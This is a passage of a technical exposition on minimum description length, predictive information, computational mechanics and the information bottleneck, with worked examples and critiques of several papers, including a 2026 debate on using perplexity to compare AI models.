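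The construction depends on the prior and on the class. If naming rule j takes 2 log j bits instead of log j, the possible gap shrinks but does not disappear. If the class has a finite VC dimension, there are too few rules for one that fits the data by chance to keep turning up. Grünwald and Langford also concede that Bayesians usually use a different method to convert yes-or-no classifiers, such as decision trees, into probability models, and that this method avoids the problem by using a much larger class.

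One fix is to minimise the Occam bound instead of the code length. With 1,000 examples and δ = 1/1,000, the bound on the error is 47% for the lucky rule and 26% for rule 0, so the learner picks rule 0. A two-part code favours the lucky rule because describing it takes 616 bits and removes 717 bits of corrections, but in the bound those 616 bits add about 46 percentage points and remove only 20 points of training error. Grünwald and Langford prove that a learner of this kind approaches the lowest error in the class for every prior that gives each rule some weight.

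Grünwald later proposed a different repair, which gives the data less influence. The learner minimises

L(H) + η · L(D|H),

where the learning rate η is below 1. With η = 1/3, the weighted total for rule 0 is about 241 bits, and every other rule has a total above 280.

The repair works only if η is low enough. Let p* be the model in the class with the lowest expected log loss. The central requirement in the proofs is that, for every model p in the class,

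E[(p(y|x) / p*(y|x))^η] ≤ 1,

where the average is over the true source of the examples. If p* is the truth, η = 1 always satisfies this. In the example, a model that combines one of the worse rules with an assumed error rate of zero gives 1.4 when η = 1, while no model exceeds 1 when η = 1/3.

The right rate depends on the unknown source, so the learner has to estimate the rate. Grünwald's Safe Bayesian algorithm tries several rates and keeps the one with the lowest prequential loss, but it scores forecasts from single models drawn at random according to their weights. Scoring the mixture would hide the problem, because the mixture compresses well even when most of the models in it predict badly. A low rate also slows learning. At η = 1/3, it takes three times as much data to outweigh a given difference in L(H). Lowering the rate is meant to find the model with the lowest log loss, which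 in this example also makes the fewest mistakes but in other model classes may not.

### Bits that matter for a task

Even without misspecification, code length weights every bit equally, while a task may depend on only a few of them. Suppose a text of 10,000 words contains ten numerical answers. One model saves 0.01 bits on every word through slightly better grammar, or 100 bits in total. Another saves 3 bits on each answer by raising the answer's probability from 10% to 80%, or 30 bits in total. The first model compresses the text better, but the second is more useful to someone who needs the answers.

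In late 2026, researchers disputed how far this matters for language models. Pachocki (2026), the chief scientist of OpenAI, proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that AI developers compare their models by perplexity, which is 2 raised to the average log loss per token. He argued that the abilities of modern AI come mainly from training a compressor on a very large amount of data. As a first step towards shared safety limits, he published OpenAI's own measurements of 13 models on unseen data from the company's code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025.

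Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer of Anthropic, replied in December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he agreed that the loss helps to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, the stage in which it learns to predict text. But the loss does not depend on the next stage, reinforcement learning, in which models learn to solve problems and write code. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 have about the same loss, but they score 127 and 149 on a measure of general ability (Lorica, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, 2026). Kaplan also pointed out that GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but also a lower score, 137, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026). He warned, too, that a developer could make its loss look worse without weakening the model.

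These comparisons set a model's loss after pretraining against the ability of the finished model. They show that later training can add a great deal of ability that the loss misses, not that loss is a poor measure of what pretraining teaches. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated the size of this gain for reasoning models whose weights are public. Among models with the same perplexity, ability scores rose about half as fast as those of the best public models overall (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). The estimate was about the same whether Ivanov measured perplexity on code or on web text, but it may not apply to the leading companies' private models.

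## Predictive information: what the past tells about the future

Predictive information is the mutual information between the past and the future of a process. It counts only the information in the past that helps predict the future, so it measures structure separately from noise. Log loss does not separate the two. A low loss can mean that a stream contains little to learn, as with a constant sequence, which takes almost no bits to encode. A noisy stream can have a high loss and still contain a great deal of structure.

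### The part of entropy that grows more slowly than length

Let S(n) be the entropy of a block of n consecutive symbols from a stationary process, meaning one whose statistics do not change over time. A block of n symbols and the m symbols after it share

I(n, m) = S(n) + S(m) − S(n + m)

bits. The block entropy has two parts, S(n) = h·n + S₁(n). Here h is the entropy rate, and S₁(n) is a remainder that grows more slowly than n. The h terms cancel, because h·n + h·m − h·(n + m) = 0. As m increases, the difference between S₁(m) and S₁(n + m) shrinks to zero. The information that n symbols contain about the whole future is therefore

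I_pred(n) = S₁(n).

In *Predictability, complexity and learning*, Bialek, Nemenman and Tishby (2001) describe predictability as a deviation from extensivity, the property that entropy is proportional to the length of the sequence. Physicists had already studied the limit of predictive information for an unlimited past under several names, including excess entropy.

Four binary processes show how the remainder behaves.

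| Process | Entropy of n symbols (bits) | Entropy rate | Predictive information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair coin flips | n | 1 | 0 |
| 0101… or 1010…, equally likely | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Chain that changes symbol with probability 0.1 | 1 + 0.469(n − 1) | 0.469 | 0.531 |
| Coin of unknown bias | about 0.721n + ½ log n − 0.6 | 0.721 | about ½ log n − 0.6 |

Past coin flips contain no information about future ones. In the alternating sequence, the first symbol determines all the others, so the past provides one bit about the future. If a fixed pattern repeats every 1,024 symbols, the past provides up to 10 bits, the number needed to specify the current position in the pattern.

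In the chain, the first symbol has an entropy of one bit and each later one adds 0.469 bits. Only the most recent symbol helps with prediction. It reduces the uncertainty about the next symbol from 1 bit to 0.469 bits, so the predictive information is 0.531 bits, however long the past is.

In the last process, someone draws a coin's bias uniformly between 0 and 1 and then tosses that coin repeatedly. Ten tosses contain 1.23 bits about the future, a hundred contain 2.74, and a thousand contain 4.38. Less than 4% of the 74.9 bits of entropy in a hundred tosses concern the future, and the share falls to 0.6% for a thousand tosses. The share also falls as n grows in any other process with a positive entropy rate, because S₁(n) grows more slowly than n. Bialek and colleagues conclude that most of what an observer records is irrelevant to predicting the future.

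They also present predictive information as a property of the data that requires no choice of model class, but in the coin example it depends on the range of biases that the coin might have had. If the observer knows the bias, the tosses are independent and the predictive information is zero. The same record of heads and tails can therefore come from a process with no predictive information or from one where it grows without limit. Someone has to specify the range of biases, much as an analyst using minimum description length has to specify a model class.

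### Finite, logarithmic and power-law growth

Bialek and colleagues distinguish processes whose predictive information stays finite, grows as the logarithm of n, or grows as a power of n. They demonstrated all three with simulated Ising chains, rows of binary "spins" in which a number called the coupling determines how strongly two spins tend to agree. Each chain had a billion spins. In the finite case, every pair of neighbours had the same fixed coupling, and a spin differed from the previous one about 12% of the time. In the logarithmic case, the simulation drew a new coupling every 400,000 spins. In the power-law case, the simulation also drew new couplings at these intervals, but spins at all distances interacted, with a typical strength inversely proportional to the distance.

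The entropies of all three chains looked like straight lines when plotted against block length. After Bialek and colleagues subtracted the linear part, the remainder was constant for the first chain, logarithmic for the second and a power law for the third. The difference reflects how much there is to learn. In the first chain, only the latest spin helps predict the spins that follow. In the second, a longer block gives a better estimate of one unknown number. In the third, longer blocks reveal more of the weak couplings.

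The logarithm comes from the same trade-off that sets the cost of a parameter in a two-part code. Suppose a process draws K parameters, written together as α, from a prior P(α) and then produces N independent observations from the distribution Q(x|α). If the true values are ᾱ, the probability of the data is

P(x₁, …, x_N) = Π Q(xᵢ|ᾱ) · ∫ P(α) Π [Q(xᵢ|α) / Q(xᵢ|ᾱ)] dα.

The first product is the probability of the data for an observer who knows the parameters. On average it contributes the linear part of the entropy, so the integral must account for S₁(N).

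For large N, the product of ratios inside the integral is roughly 2^(−N·D), where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of Q(x|α) from the true distribution. The integral then measures how much of the prior belongs to parameter values that N observations cannot yet distinguish from the true ones. Close to ᾱ, the divergence grows with the square of the distance, so these values lie within a distance of about 1/√N. In K dimensions they fill a volume proportional to N^(−K/2). Taking minus the logarithm gives

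S₁(N) ≈ (K/2) log N + a constant.

With a uniform prior and 100 tosses of a fair coin, the integral is about one eighth, which corresponds to 3 bits. Chance variation in the tosses, which the approximation ignores, lowers the figure by about 0.7 bits. Bialek and colleagues show that this correction stays bounded as N grows if a dimension similar to the VC dimension is finite.

The result matches the (k/2) log n bits that minimum description length assigns to k parameters. For independent observations, this is because S₁(N) is exactly the average number of extra bits that a Bayesian mixture needs compared with a code based on the true parameters. A learner therefore uses as many extra bits while estimating the parameters as the data contain about the future. Rissanen's stochastic complexity has the same leading term but a different constant, because it compares the code with the best fit in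 hindsight and minimizes the worst-case excess. For 100 coin tosses, its parameter term is 3.7 bits, compared with 2.7 for S₁(N).

K counts only parameters that have separate effects, so two parameters that influence the data only through their sum count as one. The derivation also works for dependent observations if the correlations that remain once the parameters are known add only a bounded amount to the predictive information. If those correlations contribute a logarithmic term of their own, the two terms add up, and we cannot tell them apart from the predictive information alone. Bialek and colleagues give the example of spins with long-range interactions, which can sometimes be described equally well as independent spins in a shared magnetic field of unknown strength.

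Power-law growth occurs when no fixed number of parameters is enough, for instance when a learner knows only that a probability density is smooth. More data then reveal finer detail and improve the estimates of what is already visible. The histogram that needs more bins as the data grow is one example, and its total excess loss grows as n^(1/3). Nemenman (2000), in *Information Theory and Learning*, simulated a similar problem and found that a Bayesian learner can infer from the data how smooth the density is, because averaging over candidate densities itself penalises those that are needlessly complex.

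### Whether English belongs to the power-law class

Bialek and colleagues suspected that the predictive information in language grows as a power law. Shannon had thought that the uncertainty about the next character of English levels off after about a hundred characters of context. Hilberg later argued that Shannon's data fit a decline proportional to 1/√N, where N is the number of characters of context. If that decline continued, the predictive information would grow as √N.

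Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025), in *Large language models and the entropy of English*, extended the measurement to contexts of about 10,000 characters. They gave real text to four language models with public weights and recorded the code length of the next token. On web pages, the code length was still falling at the longest contexts, though much more slowly than one would expect from shorter contexts. On poetry, it seemed to level off.

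A model's code length is only an upper bound on the true uncertainty, so part of the decline could reflect how these models use long contexts. Scheibner and colleagues therefore also looked for correlations in the text without using a model. They found small but significant mutual information between characters thousands of positions apart. This is good evidence of long-range structure, but it does not establish Hilberg's square-root law.

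The source of the structure is also uncertain. Distant characters may depend on each other directly, or the whole text may share a hidden topic or style that a reader gradually identifies. *Scaling limit of the Random Language Model* (2026) takes the second view and attributes the slow decline to continuing uncertainty about the text's effective grammar. Measurements of predictive information alone may be unable to show which explanation is right, for the same reason that they cannot distinguish interacting spins from spins in a shared field.

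### The learning curve

The rate at which predictive information grows describes how quickly an ideal forecaster improves. Let ℓ(k) be the entropy of the next symbol when the forecaster knows the k symbols before it. The learning curve is

Λ(k) = ℓ(k) − h = I_pred(k + 1) − I_pred(k).

Λ(k) is the extra loss from knowing only the last k symbols instead of the entire past. For the chain that changes symbol with probability 0.1, Λ(0) is 0.531 bits and Λ(k) is zero for every k ≥ 1. For the coin of unknown bias, Λ(k) is about 0.72/k bits, the same as the extra loss of the Krichevsky–Trofimov rule.

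When a learner fits K coefficients to N noisy measurements, its expected squared error on a new measurement is approximately (1 + K/N) times the variance of the noise. The term K/N is twice the learning curve, expressed in nats. With ten coefficients and a thousand measurements, the expected squared error is therefore about 1% above the noise variance.

Morawski and colleagues extended the logarithmic law to dependent data in which the influence of the past fades exponentially. For a process with p unknown parameters, they derive

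Λ(k) ≈ p/(2k) nats,

so that 2k·Λ(k) estimates the number of parameters. Their appendix also states that k·Λ(k) tends to zero, which contradicts this law, since under it the product tends to p/2. The proof of that statement establishes only that the product grows more slowly than k.

One way to estimate predictive information is to train a neural network to tell real pairs of past and future segments from mismatched ones. The more reliably the network can do this, the higher the estimate. The method was tested on a three-dimensional autoregressive process, in which each value is a multiple of the average of the last 5 or 10 values, plus noise. In both cases, the estimated learning curve fell close to zero at the correct memory length.

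The estimates become unreliable for data with many dimensions. In one test, each component of a series had a correlation of 0.9 with its own previous value. With one component, the true predictive information is 0.83 nats, and three network designs gave estimates of 0.77, 0.82 and 0.44. With 100 components, the true value is 83 nats, and the same designs gave 4.4, 5.5 and 64. The design that was most accurate with one component missed more than 90% of the information with 100. A low estimate for data with many dimensions is therefore weak evidence that the data have little structure.

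### Testing the "minimal achievable risk"

Morawski and colleagues also use the learning curve to estimate the lowest loss that any forecaster could achieve, which they call the minimal achievable risk. If a model Q uses k past symbols and has an expected loss of R(Q), they prove that

lowest achievable loss ≤ R(Q) − Λ(k).

The reasoning is sound because no model limited to k symbols can have a loss below ℓ(k), which is Λ(k) above the entropy rate. The paper's estimate is the smallest value of the right-hand side over a set of trained models.

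The inequality limits the optimum from above, so the best forecaster does at least this well and may do much better. In their conclusion, however, Morawski and colleagues describe the estimate as a lower bound on the performance of any predictor and treat a model close to it as nearly optimal. That would follow only if one of the models already made the best possible use of its k symbols and the estimate of Λ(k) were accurate.

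In their Ising experiment, Morawski and colleagues generated sequences of ten million spins in blocks, drawing a new coupling J for each block from a standard normal distribution. Two kinds of neural network predicted the next spin from between 1 and 19 previous ones. With blocks of 10,000 spins, the lowest losses were 0.485 and 0.487 nats, while the estimated minimum achievable risk was 0.372. The researchers concluded that the networks' predictions were suboptimal.

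In this case the true floor can be calculated. For a given coupling, the entropy rate is

ln(2 cosh J) − J · tanh J nats.

Averaging this over the normal distribution gives 0.462 nats, or 0.67 bits. Even a forecaster who knew every coupling could not expect a lower loss. With a thousand blocks, the average for the couplings actually drawn would typically differ from 0.462 by only about 0.006, so a loss of 0.372 was not achievable.

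The error comes from the estimated learning curve at the shortest contexts, where the correct values can also be calculated.

| Previous spins known | Lowest possible loss | Better network's loss | True Λ(k) | Estimated Λ(k) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.231 | 0.321 |
| 2 | 0.613 | 0.620 | 0.151 | 0.206 |

When the coupling is unknown, one previous spin doesn't help predict the next, because the next spin is as likely to differ from it as to match. The networks' loss was about ln 2 = 0.693, which is correct. Subtracting the true Λ(1) from this loss would have given exactly 0.462, but the estimate of Λ(1) was too high by 0.09. This made the result too low, and taking the minimum over all context lengths selected it.

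The networks were close to optimal. By the p/(2k) law, a forecaster given 19 previous spins has an extra loss of about 0.026 nats, so its best possible loss is around 0.49. The law fit this experiment well. At k = 10, the estimated number of parameters was 0.96, close to the correct value of 1.

In a single block of ten million spins, the coupling never changes, so only the previous spin helps predict the next. The lowest possible loss should therefore be the same for every context length, but the networks' losses ranged from 0.07 to 0.69 with no trend. Most likely, each training run used a newly drawn coupling. If so, the reported minimum of about 0.07 reflects the most predictable chain in the set rather than an effect of block size.

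A better estimator would bring the figure closer to the true entropy rate, but the figure still wouldn't be a lower bound on loss, because any loss a model achieves is only an upper bound on the entropy rate. For the encrypted English text, no practical model would get near that rate. A lower bound for practical forecasters would require a definition of entropy that accounts for limited computing time.

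### How much memory prediction needs

Predictive information measures how many bits the past and future share, but a forecaster may have to store more. In the 1980s James Crutchfield and others developed computational mechanics, a theory of how processes store information. One of its aims is to find the smallest memory sufficient for prediction.

Two pasts belong to the same causal state if they give the same probabilities for every possible future. A forecaster who knows the current causal state can forget everything else about the past. The statistical complexity of a process is the entropy of its causal states, which is the average number of bits needed to record the current one. In *Computational Mechanics*, Shalizi and Crutchfield (1999) proved that causal states predict as well as the complete past and that no other summary with this property has a lower entropy.

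*Pattern Discovery and Computational Mechanics* also proves that statistical complexity is never less than the predictive information about the whole future. This is because the causal state contains everything in the past that is relevant to the future, and a variable cannot share more bits with the future than its own entropy. The two quantities are equal for fair coin flips, which have a single causal state and need no memory, and for the alternating sequence, which has two states and needs one bit.

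The complexity and the predictive information differ for the chain that changes symbol with probability 0.1. Its causal state is the last symbol, which takes one bit to store, but the predictive information is only 0.531 bits. The other 0.469 bits are the uncertainty that someone who saw only the future would have about the last symbol. If the probability of a change rises to 0.49, the predictive information falls to 0.0003 bits, but the best possible forecast still requires one bit of memory. At exactly 0.5, the two states merge and the complexity drops to zero.

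An observer who starts without knowing the causal state has to infer it from the data. *What Is a Pattern in Statistical Mechanics?* (2026), which applies the theory to chains of spins, uses the term "transient" for the states of knowledge that occur only during this inference. For the two-state chain, the observer needs only one symbol to learn the causal state.

These results complicate the search for a single measure of complexity. Bialek and colleagues argue that the part of predictive information that grows without limit is the only measure that satisfies certain simple requirements. By that measure, the alternating sequence, the two-state chain and fair coin flips all have zero complexity. Statistical complexity distinguishes the first two from coin flips, but it has the same value for both, even though the alternating sequence is perfectly predictable and the chain can be almost random.

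The gap can also grow with the amount of data. For the coin of unknown bias, an ideal forecaster has to remember how many of the n tosses were heads. With a uniform prior, all n + 1 counts are equally likely, so after 100 tosses the count takes log₂ 101 ≈ 6.7 bits to store, while the predictive information is 2.7 bits. For large n, the memory grows as log n, twice as fast as the predictive information. Most of the extra bits specify the count more precisely than the forecasts require. A forecaster who records only which of ten equal ranges contains the count needs about 3.3 bits and keeps most of the predictive information. The past–future bottleneck generalises this rounding to other processes.

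## The information bottleneck and its past–future form

The information bottleneck is a general method for finding compact summaries such as the rounded count of heads. *The information bottleneck method* (Tishby, Pereira and Bialek, 1999) posed the problem of finding, for any two related variables X and Y, a representation T that contains as few bits as possible about X and as many as possible about Y.

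### Relevance as information about a second variable

The information bottleneck builds on rate–distortion theory, Shannon's theory of lossy compression. The user chooses a distortion function, which measures the harm done by replacing x with t, and the theory gives the smallest I(X;T) that keeps the average distortion below a chosen limit. For example, 0.53 bits per symbol are enough to reproduce fair coin flips with 10% errors, although a sender can approach this figure only by encoding many flips together.

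Often nobody knows the right distortion function. The transcript of a speech takes far fewer bits than the recording X, so a compressor can drop most of the recording. Which features it should keep depends on whether the listener wants the words or the speaker's identity. Tishby and colleagues let the user choose a second variable Y, such as the transcript or the speaker's name, and define the relevant information in X as the information X provides about Y.

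T depends on X alone, possibly with added randomness, so it can't contain information about Y that X lacks. The unknown is the rule p(t|x), which gives the probability of each representation t for each x. The best rule minimises

I(X;T) − β · I(T;Y).

The user sets β, which is the number of bits about X that one bit about Y is worth. If β is 1 or less, the best T is a constant, which contains no information, because T never has more information about Y than about X. A larger β makes a more detailed T worthwhile.

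The information curve plots the largest achievable I(T;Y) against I(X;T). It rises from zero towards I(X;Y), flattening along the way, and its slope at each point is 1/β. The slope cannot exceed 1, because one bit about X provides at most one bit about Y. *Information Bottleneck for Gaussian Variables* (Chechik, Globerson and colleagues, 2005) gives this limit, whereas Tishby and colleagues wrote incorrectly that the curve starts with an infinite slope.

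### The past as input and the future as target

Still, Crutchfield and Ellison (2007) point out in *Optimal Causal Inference* that a time series contains its own relevant variable. In the past–future bottleneck, X is the past and Y, the relevant variable, is the future. I(X;Y) is then the predictive information, I(X;T) measures memory, and I(T;Y) is the part of the predictive information that the memory retains.

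In the two-state chain that changes symbol with probability 0.1, an exact copy of the last symbol contains 1 bit about that symbol and provides all 0.53 bits of predictive information. A copy that is wrong 10% of the time contains only 0.53 bits about the last symbol. It differs from the next symbol if either the copy is wrong or the chain changes symbol, but not both, which has probability 2 · 0.1 · 0.9 = 0.18. This leaves 0.68 bits of uncertainty about the next symbol, so the noisy copy provides 0.32 bits of predictive information.

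| Errors in the copy | Bits about the past | Bits about the future | β at which this copy is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 0.53 | no finite value |
| 5.4% | 0.70 | 0.41 | 2.00 |
| 10% | 0.53 | 0.32 | 1.81 |
| 20% | 0.28 | 0.17 | 1.66 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 1.56 or less |

No other representation of the past provides more information about the future with the same amount of memory. Memory is most useful at first, when each hundredth of a bit provides 0.0064 bits about the future. Increasing memory from 0.53 bits to a full bit adds only 0.21 bits about the future.

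The information the noisy copy keeps about the past equals the total predictive information only because copying errors and symbol changes are equally likely here. Even so, the copy captures just 60% of the predictive information. A forecaster cannot store the predictive part of a symbol separately from the rest.

In *Information Theory and The Perception-Action Cycle*, Tishby (2008) interprets the trade-off through a gambler who pays for memory and bets at even odds on the next bit. If the gambler bets as well as the memory allows, the money grows at a rate of I(T;Y) doublings per bet. On this chain, it typically grows by 45% per bet with the exact copy and 25% with the noisy one.

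### Solving for the representation

Tishby and colleagues proved that the best rule satisfies three equations at once:

p(t|x) = p(t) · 2^(−β · D(p(y|x)‖p(y|t))) / Z(x),

p(t) = Σ p(t|x) p(x),

p(y|t) = Σ p(y|x) p(x|t).

Here Z(x) makes the probabilities for each x add up to 1. The first equation makes an input x likely to get the representation t if t is common and leads to nearly the same forecast of Y as x does. The other two equations give how common each t is and the forecast it leads to.

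The first equation has the same form as the solution in rate–distortion theory, with the Kullback–Leibler divergence as the distortion function. This divergence follows from the objective, so it doesn't have to be chosen separately. Its average value is I(X;Y) − I(T;Y), the extra log loss of a forecaster who sees T instead of X. In the chain, seeing the 10% copy instead of X raises the forecaster's log loss from 0.47 to 0.68 bits, so the average distortion is 0.21 bits. The information bottleneck is therefore lossy compression in which distortion is the increase in log loss when predicting Y. Researchers worked out this connection only later, according to the survey *On the Information Bottleneck Problems* (2020).

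To solve the equations, an algorithm starts with any rule p(t|x), calculates p(t) and p(y|t) from it, uses them to calculate a new rule, and repeats. For the chain with β = 2, a copy with a starting error rate of 30% improves to 25.7%, 21.2% and 16.9% in the first three rounds and settles at 5.4%. With β = 1.5, the error rate rises from 30% towards 50%, where the copy is pure noise.

The method extends the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm from rate–distortion theory. Blahut–Arimoto always finds the best rule for a given set of representatives, but the bottleneck algorithm may not, because its forecasts p(y|t) change along with the rule. For example, if the copy's error rate starts at exactly 50%, it stays there at every β, although a better solution exists whenever β exceeds 1.56. In practice, Still and colleagues change β in small steps and use each solution to find the next.

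### Causal states as the limit of cheap memory

At very large β, prediction matters far more than memory, and the bottleneck gives a minimal sufficient statistic. A statistic is sufficient if it retains everything in the data about an unknown parameter, and minimal if nothing in it could be dropped without losing some of that information. For tosses of a coin with unknown bias, the number of heads is minimal sufficient. Shamir, Sabato and Tishby (2010), in *Learning and generalization with the information bottleneck*, prove that the minimal sufficient statistics are exactly the representations with the least information about X among those with the most information about Y. At lower β, the bottleneck gives approximate versions, which are useful because sufficient statistics of a fixed size exist only for a special family of distributions.

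For prediction, the minimal sufficient statistic of the past is the causal state. Shalizi and Crutchfield (2000), in *Information Bottlenecks, Causal States, and Statistical Relevance Bases*, connected causal states to the information bottleneck soon after the bottleneck appeared. Still and colleagues later proved that the past–future bottleneck recovers the causal states as the penalty on memory approaches zero. The penalty must stay above zero because a copy of the entire past predicts as well as the causal state, and without a penalty the two would score equally.

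How much a forecaster gains from compressing the causal states depends on the process. Still and colleagues consider the sequence 0011 repeated forever, which has four causal states and two bits of predictive information. Their best two-state model distinguishes only whether the next two symbols will be the same or different. It uses one bit of memory and captures one bit of predictive information, so the forecaster loses one bit of prediction for each bit of memory saved. Under this model a regular sequence looks partly random, because the forecaster has to guess between 00 and 11 or between 01 and 10.

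At the other extreme, for a chain that changes symbol with probability 0.49, one bit of memory yields only 0.0003 bits of information about the future. The bottleneck keeps nothing about the past unless β exceeds 2,500. The method can therefore show that a causal state exists but that remembering it barely helps prediction, which statistical complexity alone cannot show.

### The Gaussian solution

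If X and Y are lists of numbers with a joint normal distribution, the solution has an exact formula. Chechik and colleagues show that the best T consists of weighted sums of the components of X plus random noise. When X and Y are single numbers with correlation ρ, the information curve is

I(T;Y) = −½ log(1 − ρ² · (1 − 2^(−2·I(X;T)))).

Suppose each value of a series has a correlation ρ of 0.8 with the next, and only the latest value helps with prediction. The predictive information is 0.74 bits. Recording the latest value exactly would take infinitely many bits, because it is a real number, but most of those bits have almost no effect on the forecast. One bit of memory provides 0.47 bits about the future, two provide 0.66 and three provide 0.72. Storing any information is worthwhile only if β exceeds 1/ρ², which is 1.56. The two-state chain has the same threshold because its neighbouring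 symbols also have a correlation of 0.8.

With several components, the solution uses canonical correlation analysis, which Harold Hotelling introduced in 1935. This method finds the weighted sum of past values and the weighted sum of future values that are most correlated with each other. It then finds the most correlated pair that is uncorrelated with the first, and so on. In the bottleneck, T starts to include the i-th sum of past values when β passes 1/ρᵢ², where ρᵢ is the correlation of the i-th pair.

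For example, if two pairs have correlations of 0.9 and 0.5, the thresholds are 1.23 and 4. The first 1.84 bits of memory all go to the first sum, and storing anything about the second is worthwhile only after that. Analysts who use canonical correlations alone usually use a significance test to decide how many pairs to keep. In the bottleneck, β determines both the number of sums and the precision of each.

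In *Past-future information bottleneck in dynamical systems*, Creutzig, Globerson and Tishby (2009) applied the Gaussian solution to systems that turn a series of inputs into a series of outputs. As β increases, the compressed description gains one dimension after another. *Information theory for model reduction in stochastic dynamical systems* (2023) derives a related result for random systems that need not be linear. Under strong compression, the variables most worth keeping are those whose influence fades most slowly.

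### A summary that no system can produce

In *Dynamics Aware Past-Future Information Bottleneck*, Chung and Tiomkin (2026) object that generally no working system can implement the optimal linear map from past inputs to future outputs. They consider state-space systems, which store a list of numbers called the state. At each step, the system updates the state using its previous value and the latest input. The output is a weighted sum of the numbers in the state.

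If the system's rules don't change over time, the effect of an input on an output depends only on the time between them. For example, the latest input must affect the output three steps ahead exactly as an input two steps earlier affects the next output, because both pairs are three steps apart. A table of these effects, with past inputs along one side and future outputs along the other, is therefore a Hankel matrix, meaning that its entries are equal along each diagonal in one direction. The closed-form solution does not require these entries to be equal, so it usually breaks the pattern, and then no state-space system of any size can produce the table.

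Engineers can replace the optimal table with that of a similar real system, but they lose predictive information. Chung and Tiomkin instead search only among tables with the Hankel pattern. They tested both approaches on a simulation of two masses connected by springs, with five random input series. At β = 2.06, the typical error of the predicted trajectories was 8.33 with the standard method and 1.59 with theirs. At β = 2.40, the errors were 5.65 and 1.36. Restricting the search had little effect on the information curve. The test covers one small linear system, and they leave nonlinear systems for future work.

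Despite the objection, the information curve is still an upper limit on what a given amount of memory can achieve. The objection matters to anyone who wants to run the compressed model, because the bottleneck selects a good summary of the past at one moment without requiring that the summary can be updated. Suppose a forecaster remembers only which of ten ranges contains the share of heads so far. After another toss, the forecaster cannot tell whether the share has crossed into the next range, and so needs the full count to calculate the new summary. *Information Bottleneck Approach to Predictive Inference* describes an alternative in which the new state may depend only on the previous state and the latest observation. The review also notes that results from the basic method can depend on how much past and future the analyst includes.

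### How the bottleneck differs from minimum description length

The bottleneck and minimum description length both balance a number of bits against the quality of predictions, measured by log loss. But minimum description length requires a lossless code, which must include the bits needed to reproduce every symbol, so noise takes up most of the code for a noisy stream. The bottleneck is lossy, and the best T leaves out, as far as possible, bits about the past that do not help predict the future, since they add to the number of bits without improving the predictions.

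The bottleneck also assumes that the joint distribution of X and Y is known. The calculation for the chain took the 10% chance of a change as given. A learner using minimum description length has to estimate that chance from the data, which takes about 3.7 extra bits for a string of 100 symbols. Tishby and colleagues state that their paper does not cover how to estimate the distribution. Chechik and colleagues explain that the bottleneck is still useful when the distribution is known exactly, because its goal is a compact representation rather than an estimate of the distribution.

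The third difference is in what each method penalizes. The bottleneck penalizes I(X;T), the average number of bits needed to specify the representation of one input. It does not penalize the complexity of the rule that assigns representations to inputs or of the forecasts p(y|t). Minimum description length penalizes the length of the model's description but not memory, so the predictor can use all earlier data. For a long stream from the two-state chain, the model's description length becomes negligible per symbol, while the bottleneck penalizes up to one bit of memory for each forecast.

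For example, strings of 20 random binary digits could be labelled in two ways. The label could be the last digit, or it could come from a table that gives each of the 1,048,576 possible strings a label chosen by coin flip. In both cases, the bottleneck can set T equal to the label, so that T keeps one bit of information about the string and provides one bit about the label. By this measure, the two relationships are equally simple. In a two-part code, however, the first rule takes a few bits to state and the table takes about a million. Given 1,000 labelled examples, minimum description length would select the first rule if it fitted, but it would never select the table, because listing the 1,000 labels would take fewer bits.

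Chechik and colleagues compare I(X;T) to the code length of an internal representation in minimum description length. The comparison is accurate, but it does not extend to the code length of the rule. A low I(X;T) is therefore not evidence that a learner could have found the rule from little data.

### A bound for finite samples

Analysts rarely know the joint distribution, so they count how often each pair of values occurs in a sample and use these frequencies instead. This can fail badly. Suppose each of 1,000 strings of 20 random digits is labelled by a separate coin flip. Almost every string occurs only once, so within the sample the string determines the label. The estimated information is about 1 bit, and the algorithm can find a one-bit representation that seems to predict the label perfectly, although the true information is zero.

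Smaller errors of the same kind occur even when every input appears several times. With 10,000 fair coin flips, the previous ten flips typically appear to provide about 0.07 bits of information about the next, when the true value is zero. Still and colleagues correct for this upward bias when they estimate the number of causal states from data. According to *Information Bottleneck Approach to Predictive Inference*, the correction generally works well only if there are many more observations than bins to count them in.

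Shamir and colleagues derived guarantees for these estimates. Let m be the number of examples and |T| the number of values that T can take, and write Î for information estimated from the sample. For a rule p(t|x) chosen before seeing the sample, they prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

|I(T;Y) − Î(T;Y)| ≤ (3|T| + 2) · ln m · √(ln(4/δ)) / √(2m) + a term of order 1/m,

with information in nats. The number of possible inputs does not appear in the bound. With two values each for T and Y, a million examples and δ = 0.05, the estimate is within 0.24 bits of the truth. With 10,000 examples, the bound is above 1 bit and therefore vacuous, since T and Y can't share more than that.

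A learner that uses the sample to choose T needs a guarantee for all rules at once. For this case, the main term in the bound of Shamir and colleagues is proportional to

√(|T| · |X| / m) · ln m,

where |X| is the number of possible inputs. For the strings of 20 digits, the bound remains vacuous until there are billions of examples, so it gives no support to the false discovery above. The bound is more useful when Y has many values. For example, sorting 1,000 documents into ten groups by the words they contain involves a joint distribution with 50 million entries if there are 50,000 possible words. But |T| · |X| is only 10,000, so the sample can be too small to estimate the whole distribution and still be large enough to assess the groups.

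Another version of the bound has a leading term proportional to √(|T| · I(X;T) / m) · ln m, so the bound on the gap between estimated and true information is smaller when the representation contains fewer bits about the input. This gives a formal reason to limit I(X;T) as a safeguard against overfitting. However, the bound's constants depend on the distributions of X and Y, and they must become very large when there are many possible inputs. In the example with random labels, T contains only one bit about X, yet the estimate of its information about the label is wrong by a full bit.

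These results only partly close the gap with minimum description length, because they do not penalize complicated rules. Their guarantees instead hold for all rules at once and depend on the number of possible inputs. For a past of k binary symbols this number is 2^k, which soon exceeds any realistic sample size as k grows. The proofs also require independent examples, but successive windows of a single stream overlap, so applying the bound to the past–future bottleneck would need an additional assumption, such as mixing.

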